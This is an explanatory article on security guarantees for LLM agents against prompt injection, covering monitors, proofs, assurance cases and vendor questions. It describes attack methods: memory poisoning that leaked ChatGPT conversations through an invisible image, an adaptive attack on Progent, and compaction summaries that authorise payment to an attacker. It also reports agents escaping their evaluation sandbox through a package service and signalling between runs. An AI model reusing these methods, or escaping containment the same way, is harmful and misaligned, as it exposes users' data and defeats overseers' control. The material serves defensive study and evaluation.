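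In ChatGPT's Mac app, text from an untrusted document or website could get into long-term memory, where ChatGPT keeps the user's preferences. The text then caused the app to send all the user's later conversations to the attacker through the web address of an invisible image. This attack violated the assumptions of fresh sessions, trusted channels and limited observation. A fence that lasts for one session wouldn't be enough, because the next session would start with the attacker's text already in memory and the tools available again.

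Complete mediation failed when OpenAI's agents escaped from their evaluation in July 2026. They couldn't connect to the internet directly, but a shared service for downloading software packages made outside requests on their behalf. The agents also used it to communicate between runs that should have been isolated. No outsider was directing them, but an agent that obeys an injected instruction could use the same route.

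These failures need different repairs, depending on which part of the security claim was wrong:

| What was wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | Gupta's printed formula allows the flow of information that his theorem rules out | Correct the formula or the proof |
| The implementation | A programming error made CaMeL drop the "untrusted" label from some values | Fix the code, and ideally prove that it matches the design |
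| The policy | Claude Code allowed a command that could send data | Change the rule |
| An assumption | ChatGPT's memory accepted text from outsiders | Change the product, or withdraw the security claim |

When a program has checked every step of a proof, the theorem is less likely to be wrong than the assumptions behind it. The seL4 Foundation advises anyone worried about its proofs to worry about the assumptions instead.

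### An adaptive attack on Progent

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) compares seven designs that enforce security outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and FORGE. Narisetty and colleagues object that most of the published results come from fixed sets of attacks. Such tests had also made 12 other defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues also found weaknesses that attack success rates would not reveal. In the deployed form of FIDES, for example, data that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their system, one of which leaks information when an attacker triggers an error.

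The researchers attacked only one of the seven, Progent. A language model writes its rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary software checks every call against them. The model can also change the rules after a tool returns results. The adaptive attack exploited this by presenting the attacker's action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised.

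The small model Qwen2.5-7B acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. The test used eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and the researchers ran it three times. The table shows the averages:

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded in banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded in Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
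| Attacks that succeeded in the office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded on average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. In the other two settings, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one in banking but worse overall, perhaps because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

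The evidence that Progent can resist adaptive attackers is encouraging but weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template, whereas Nasr and colleagues chose among several powerful methods for each defence. Narisetty's team also didn't try to reach the attacker's goal using only actions the rules already allowed, which is the obvious way to attack such a system. They work for LaunchSafe Research, which builds its own security tools on the same approach, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

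The results don't break down the successful attacks by cause. Flaws in the rules are the most likely explanation, because a language model wrote them and the attacks could have succeeded even if the software enforced the rules perfectly.

### When the software summarises the conversation

Progent's rules come from the user's request, so they also depend on what the software treats as that request. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long conversation approaches that limit, the agent's software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

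*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a message from the user. Progent treats the latest user message as the user's request, so after compaction it can derive its rules from a model-written summary that may include content from an attacker.

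In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much he spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. A summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. From this summary, Progent generates a new rule that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account, and the software enforces that rule correctly.

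The researchers had changed Progent to write new rules for every request. In its own integrations, Progent writes them once per session. Writing them once keeps summaries out of the rules, but the agent then completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with new rules for each request.

Another experiment resembles the case of Alice's landlord. The user states the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number but contains no instruction. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Rules based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the rules, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Rules based on the user's messages never allowed this payment. When an agent then acted on the rules from the summary, it paid the attacker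 in 33 of 80 cases.

Compaction can also lose a restriction. Of 410 sets of banking rules based on summaries that left out the attacker's account, 78 still allowed a payment to it, because they didn't limit who could receive the money.

Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. The latest models marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that retained the attacker's details. They rarely marked a false account number, which looks like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it. Let p(genuine) be the probability that its rules accept a value from a genuine record, and p(forged) the probability that they accept one from a forged record. Then

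p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ d,

where d measures how far the two kinds of text differ statistically, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for texts that a perfect test could always tell apart. If d is 0.1 and the rules accept 95% of genuine account numbers, they must accept at least 85% of forged ones. Like Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about invented approvals, this result no longer applies if the software has trustworthy evidence of the source.

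Such evidence is easy to keep for the user's own messages. Fei and colleagues' software attaches a cryptographic code to each message when it arrives and stores them all unchanged and in order. After compaction, the agent reads the summary, but the model that writes the rules receives only the stored messages. If any stored message is missing or altered, the software blocks all actions.

In 40 test cases without this protection, 7 attacks succeeded. With it, none succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. The agent completed up to 19 of the users' tasks, compared with 27 without compaction.

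The protection itself assumes that the agent cannot reach the cryptographic keys, and it counts any text the user pastes into a message as the user's. It cannot check a value that the user leaves to a document, as when Alice asks for payment to whatever account the notice gives. The researchers haven't yet built it into a product. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex so that its automatic reviewer no longer treats summaries as the user's words. The researchers' own version of that simpler rule worked while the records stayed inside one program, but forged records could pass through files the agent could edit.

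### Human approval

When untrusted text has to trigger an action, systems like CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action. A proof about the system then treats her approval as trusted, so it matters exactly what she approves.

Dongol analyses an assistant that needs Alice's approval before it sends an email. In one version, once she approves a reply, the software permits the next email, whatever it contains. An injection can make the model send an email containing her private data before the reply. That email uses up the approval, so the software blocks the reply she approved.

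In a safer version, the approval covers only the exact text that Alice saw. The injected email can now go out only if the private data happens to be identical to her reply. Dongol proves that an attacker who sees only the contents and order of the messages learns nothing extra. An attacker who can also time the messages can tell when the private data matches the reply, because the message then arrives one step early.

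Both versions assume that Alice reads what she approves. If she approves an attacker's text without reading it, the second version guarantees only that the software sends exactly that text. Narisetty and colleagues add that when a system asks for approval, attackers can try to deceive the person who gives it.

Alice can also do harm without being asked to approve anything. Most systems trust whatever she types, so if an attacker persuades her to paste his text into the chat, the system treats it as her own request.

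### Does a proof narrow what people must check?

The best argument for proofs, despite these failures, is that they leave less to check and make it easier to find. To trust an unverified kernel, someone would have to examine thousands of lines of code. The seL4 Foundation argues that its proofs reduce what must be examined to a short list of specific pieces that people can understand.

seL4's history supports the argument. The known defects have been in the places that the list told people to examine, and the developers could direct their recent audit there. The list didn't make them look in time, though, because the cache fault survived in verified versions until 2026.

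For an agent, the argument works best for trusted execution, complete mediation and mediated reads, because engineers can trace every route by which text enters the model or a request leaves it. Silent denials and limited observation are harder to check because they concern anything an attacker might notice, including features that other teams or companies built. Whether a calendar is a trusted channel can depend on a setting that Alice changes herself.

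Dongol's proofs also cover only a mathematical description of the agent and its monitor, whereas seL4's extend to the code that runs. A product based on his design would still need Anderson's second step, showing that the real program matches the design. Without it, people must also look for ordinary programming errors like the one that removed CaMeL's labels.

An agent's list of assumptions goes out of date quickly. In a single study, Fei and colleagues worked with two versions of Claude Code, 2.1.312 and 2.1.319, and two of Codex. An update that adds a memory feature or a new way to display images can break an assumption even if the monitor's code stays the same, so someone has to recheck the list for every release.

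## What assurance could look like in practice

Alice's employer could keep the list of assumptions in an assurance case, a document that states a security claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. The document also lists the events that would void the case, so that people know when to re-examine the claim. Nuclear and railway engineers have long written similar documents about safety.

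This format suits agents because no single kind of evidence covers a whole product. A proof can support one part of the claim and a test another, and the reader can see which parts were proved and which were tested.

### A case for Alice's assistant

Suppose the employer wants to claim that nobody can obtain Alice's account number by sending her assistant an email. The assistant has a fence that withdraws every tool that could send data out before the model reads any email from outside. The attacker can write whatever he likes and sees everything that reaches his server, but he can't time the assistant's steps or see its refusals. The case might look like this:

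| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Event that would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fence, no email can make the assistant send the number out | A proof about the rule, checked by a program | The product meets the theorem's conditions | A new tool, or a change to the fence's settings |
| The code follows the rule | Code review and tests, or a second proof | The compiler and the hardware work correctly | Any change to the code |
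| Every request goes through the monitor | A search for other routes out, and tests of the complete product | The search found every route | An update to the memory, the reply window or a connected app |
| The model seldom obeys an outside email | Attack success rates | Real attackers are no better than the testers | A new model, or a new kind of attack |
| Somebody notices a failure and stops it | Logs, alerts and practice drills | The logs show what happened, and outsiders can't read them | A change in staff or in what the software logs |

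The claim about the account number follows from the first three rows, and it fails if any of them fails. It doesn't need the row about the model, because the proof holds even if the model obeys every email. That row supports a different claim, that Alice's summary is accurate, which nobody has proved. A reader can check any product by removing the row about the model. If the main claim no longer follows, the product's security depends on the model.

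Christodorescu and colleagues explain why relying on the model to refuse would be a weak foundation. If a model correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Training a model never to do something also gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs the model receives.

Reviewers of the monitor's code should look closely at when it checks permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that if software checks permissions only at the start, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. This mistake would defeat a fence, because the permissions change during a session. The tests should therefore include a web request that the assistant prepares before it reads the email and sends afterwards.

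The row about routes out is the hardest to support. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants research on whether AI could examine a system and show exactly which network calls that system could ever make. He was discussing agents that defend networks, but Alice's employer needs the same kind of list. If the network blocks all connections except a few named ones, engineers can examine those exceptions instead of every feature. The block also has to cover the window in which Alice reads her replies, or the self-loading image will still get through.

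Monitoring can catch some of what the other evidence misses. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. A refused request to an unknown website just after the assistant has read a stranger's email would be a good reason for an alert. But the log of that request may contain the account number, so the log needs as much protection as the number itself.

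Successful attacks are harder to spot. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate because the agent is using its own permissions. A leak also takes only one request, and stopping the assistant afterwards doesn't get the number back. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after this summer's incidents with AI agents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

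### How to read a test

The row about the model rests on attack success rates, and these are easy to misread. The 95% bound of about 0.3% after 1,000 failed attacks comes from a short calculation. If each email has the same probability p of success, and the results are independent, the chance of 1,000 failures is

(1 − p)^1000.

This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of failed attacks, so 100 failures give 3% and 10,000 give 0.03%. A more general formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound, also works when some attacks succeed. With three successes in 1,000, the bound is about 0.8%.

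If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A run of 1,000 failed attacks can't rule out a success rate of 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Both calculations require independent trials, which real tests often lack. If testers write ten templates and generate 100 versions of each, and all the versions of a template succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials and the bound is 26% instead of 0.3%. Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The measured figure was 63%, presumably because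 some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem, because they don't pick emails at random from the testers' collection. Suppose one email in 100,000 always works. A random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, and the 0.3% bound on the average rate is still correct. But an attacker who learns from each failure can search for that email and, once he finds it, succeed every time. His attempts aren't independent, since each builds on the last, so his chance of success can rise well above the 63% in the example.

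The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attackers had, what they knew about the defence and how they did in the worst scenario. The tester's competence matters as well. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit body, has launched a standard and an accreditation for firms that test systems based on language models. This could help a buyer choose a tester, but the accreditation covers the firm rather than the systems it tests, so the buyer still has to read the firm's findings.

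### Putting probabilities into a proof

Some security rules depend on facts that software can only estimate. A rule might forbid an agent to send out documents that contain personal data, and a classifier has to judge which documents contain it. FORGE, the program that checks an agent's actions against logical rules, requires a yes or no for each such fact. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (June 2026), Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues proposed a way to keep the probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no.

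In their example of how yes-or-no labels can fail, a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of being about a confidential client and another a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the software treats both as harmless and lets the agent send their contents to an outside service. Yet the chance that at least one of them is about the client could be as high as 70%.

The new method needs three inputs:

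- The agent's tool calls so far, with a rule for how each tool passes sensitive data on. A copy of a sensitive file is sensitive, for instance, and so is any file that combines it with another.
- A range of probabilities for each uncertain fact, such as whether a file is sensitive or whether a redaction tool, which removes private details, will miss some. An engineer can get such a range from a classifier or from a test, using the Clopper-Pearson bound.
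- Anything the engineer knows about how the facts are correlated, which may be nothing.

The monitor uses these inputs to calculate an upper bound on the probability that the agent's next action breaks the rule. It blocks the action if the bound is too high.

Suppose that file A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance, and that the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. An agent redacts A, adds the contents of B and sends the result to an outside company. The result is sensitive if B is, or if A is and the redaction failed. If all three facts were independent, the probability would be

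0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and then 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the facts may not be independent. The tool may fail only on sensitive files, so the chance that A is sensitive and the redaction fails could be as high as 10%. These failures may also occur only when B is harmless, in which case the two risks simply add up:

0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

The risk is at most 30%, however the facts are correlated. A company that blocks any transfer with a calculated risk of 30% or more would stop this one if it used that bound, but would let it through if it assumed the facts were independent.

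The difference can be much larger. When the agent runs a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate twice on the same file, both runs would fail 1% of the time if their failures were independent. But the tool will probably miss the same details again, so the risk remains 10%.

An exact calculation must cover every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They prove that its answer is never lower than the exact worst case, so it may block a safe action but will never allow one that the exact calculation would block.

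The researchers tested the new method on recorded agent runs that were short enough for the exact calculation. On a benchmark of shell commands, with a limit of 20%, it blocked every run that exceeded the limit. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of them. The new method took about 0.2 seconds per run on average. Because the researchers generated the probabilities at random, the test shows that the approximation is accurate but doesn't show how often a real agent would leak.

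For prompt injection, the most important assumption is that a tool's failures don't depend on what the attacker does. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this holds if the attacker can't influence what the tool reads, or if the tool works despite the attacker's changes. They don't test either condition in practice. Alice's attacker could instruct the model to spell out her account number in words, which a redaction tool might never recognise. If the tool always failed on such text, the bound in the example would rise from 30% to 100%.

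The bound also becomes less useful as a task gets longer. If an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being sensitive, and nobody knows how they are correlated, the bound is 100%. Someone also has to describe how every tool passes data on, which isn't possible in advance for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

Two of the researchers, Christodorescu and Jha, had earlier written with others that a provable defence built on probabilistic components might be impossible. The new method takes the components' error rates as given, so it doesn't refute this. In an assurance case, it would be good evidence about ordinary mistakes, such as an agent attaching the wrong file, but much weaker evidence about mistakes caused by an attacker.

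### How governments certified operating systems

Buyers of operating systems faced a similar problem because few could judge a vendor's security claims themselves. Since around 2000, governments have certified such products under an international standard called the Common Criteria. The vendor writes a security target, which describes the product, its configuration, the threats it should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. An independent laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate.

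The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), roughly as follows:

| Level | What the evaluators examine |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Whether the product's security functions work as described |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | Also the basic design, the developer's own tests and, at EAL3, controls on development |
| EAL4 | Also the detailed design and source code |
| EAL5 and EAL6 | Also a design in a more precise, semiformal notation |
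| EAL7 | Also a formal description of the design, with proofs about it |

Even EAL7 doesn't demand a proof about the code itself, which seL4 has.

A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but only against the claims in its security target. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against a set of requirements that assumed well-behaved users and only casual attempts to break in. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that anyone who took these assumptions seriously wouldn't connect the computer to the internet or use it for email.

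Critics also object that a certificate covers only one configuration. In an extreme case from 1995, under an American scheme that preceded the Common Criteria, Windows NT 3.5 earned its security rating for use without a network connection. Few customers used it that way. Similarly, a customer who installs a security patch no longer has the exact version that the laboratory examined. Vendors can have a certificate extended to a changed product, but this takes further work.

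An agent changes much faster than an operating system did in 2002, and an evaluation can take many months. A certificate for Alice's whole assistant would probably be out of date by the time it was issued. A certificate for the monitor alone could last longer, because the monitor is small and its rule doesn't depend on the model. The security target would still have to specify the fence's settings, since a correct monitor with the wrong settings permits the leak.

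The security target is perhaps the most useful part of the system for buyers of agents. In it, the vendor must state the threats and assumptions in a standard form, and the document is often public.

### Official guidance on agents

Most of what public bodies have published on agents is advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on recommendations that the NCSC issued in August for use until it completes its formal guidance. The NCSC advises organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. For riskier uses it recommends a sandbox, a network that denies connections by default, and a separate identity for each agent with short-lived credentials. A named person should be responsible for the agent, and the organisation should be able to halt it immediately.

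The joint guidance of May 2026, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, is stricter about what agents should do. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and holds an account number is hard to reconcile with this advice. The easiest solution may be to delete the number from the assistant's memory and have Alice type it in when she needs it. TinyFish, an AI vendor, points out that the guidance also advises organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature. Leaking the account number would be irreversible, whereas Alice's employer could restore a deleted file from a backup.

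In its summary of the joint guidance, the NCSC set a minimum condition that an organisation shouldn't deploy an agent whose actions it can't understand, monitor or contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports this and adds that the NCSC refers readers to a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223. The standard's requirements bind an organisation only if it claims to meet them, or if a law or contract requires it to meet them.

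OWASP's list of risks is also advice, but from practitioners rather than a government. Coker reports that OWASP tells developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. In the 2026 list, practitioners moved "excessive agency" (giving a model too many functions, permissions or decisions) from sixth place to third.

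Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists three reasons for companies to expect more obligations: the AI Agent Standards Initiative at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US procurement requirements and the EU's AI Act. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, but procurement terms and the AI Act can bind those they cover.

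A buyer can use a contract to make advice binding without waiting for a law. Alice's employer could require its vendor to give notice before an update adds a tool or a new way for data to leave, and to show in a drill that it can halt the assistant within a few minutes.

### Rules that a non-specialist can apply

Few buyers will write an assurance case, but anyone can count an agent's powers. In October 2025 Meta proposed the "Agents Rule of Two", which says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

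- It processes untrusted content.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If an agent needs all three, Meta says it shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval.

Alice's original assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, holds her account number and opens web pages. It would pass if her employer removed any one of them. The fence applies much the same idea partway through a session, and a lockdown mode applies it from the start.

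The rule is easy to remember, and applying it would have revealed the danger in Alice's assistant before anyone attacked it. But the count is reliable only if the buyer knows the product well. A buyer who removed the web tool might conclude that the assistant could no longer communicate, and overlook that it could still do so through the window that loads images. He might also assume that a session contains nothing untrusted when the assistant's memory may still hold text from yesterday's email.

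An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. One that reads strangers' messages and can post in public might spread a scam even without private data. Willison made this objection soon after Meta published the rule, and Meta changed its diagram to describe such combinations as "lower risk" instead of "safe". An assistant that reads email and holds private data but can't send anything may still give Alice a false summary. So the rule is a good way to identify dangerous agents, but an agent that passes isn't necessarily secure.

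David C recommends another rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't read Alice's account number or delete her files, so an assistant reading his email shouldn't be able to either. But he can send her text, so the assistant may still show her a summary. This rule is stricter than Meta's and covers deletion as well as leaks. It would also stop the assistant from paying a genuine refund, because the claimant has no right to make payments himself.

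According to David C, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Alice's employer can therefore quickly judge the stakes by going through the list of tools and asking what an attacker could do with each.

### Questions for a vendor

David C tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims that it can "stop" prompt injection. "Provably secure" deserves the same suspicion, although a vendor may have a real proof of something narrower. These questions should bring out what it is:

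1. What does the theorem say, in one sentence? "The software enforces its settings" is a much weaker claim than "no email can make the assistant send out the account number".
2. What can the attacker do and see? The answer should cover whether he can time the agent's steps and whether he can tell that the software has refused a request.
3. Is the proof about the code that customers run or about a design? If it is about a design, the vendor should explain how it checked that the code matches.
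4. Does the proof apply with our settings, and with the apps we intend to connect?
5. Which assumptions does it need, and who makes sure that each one stays true? Some will be the customer's responsibility, such as who can write to a shared calendar.
6. What happens if the model obeys every injected instruction? If private data could then leave, the security depends on the model, and the buyer should ask for attack success rates.
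7. Who attacked the complete product, what did they know about the defence, and how many attempts did they have? A vendor that offers only an average from a fixed set of attacks hasn't answered this.
8. Which kinds of harm does the claim leave out? False summaries, deleted files and payments to the wrong account are the likeliest.
9. How many of our ordinary tasks can the agent complete with the protection on, and how often will it ask a person for approval? The buyer should measure this in a trial with its own work.
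10. Which changes to the product void the claim, and will you tell us before you make them?
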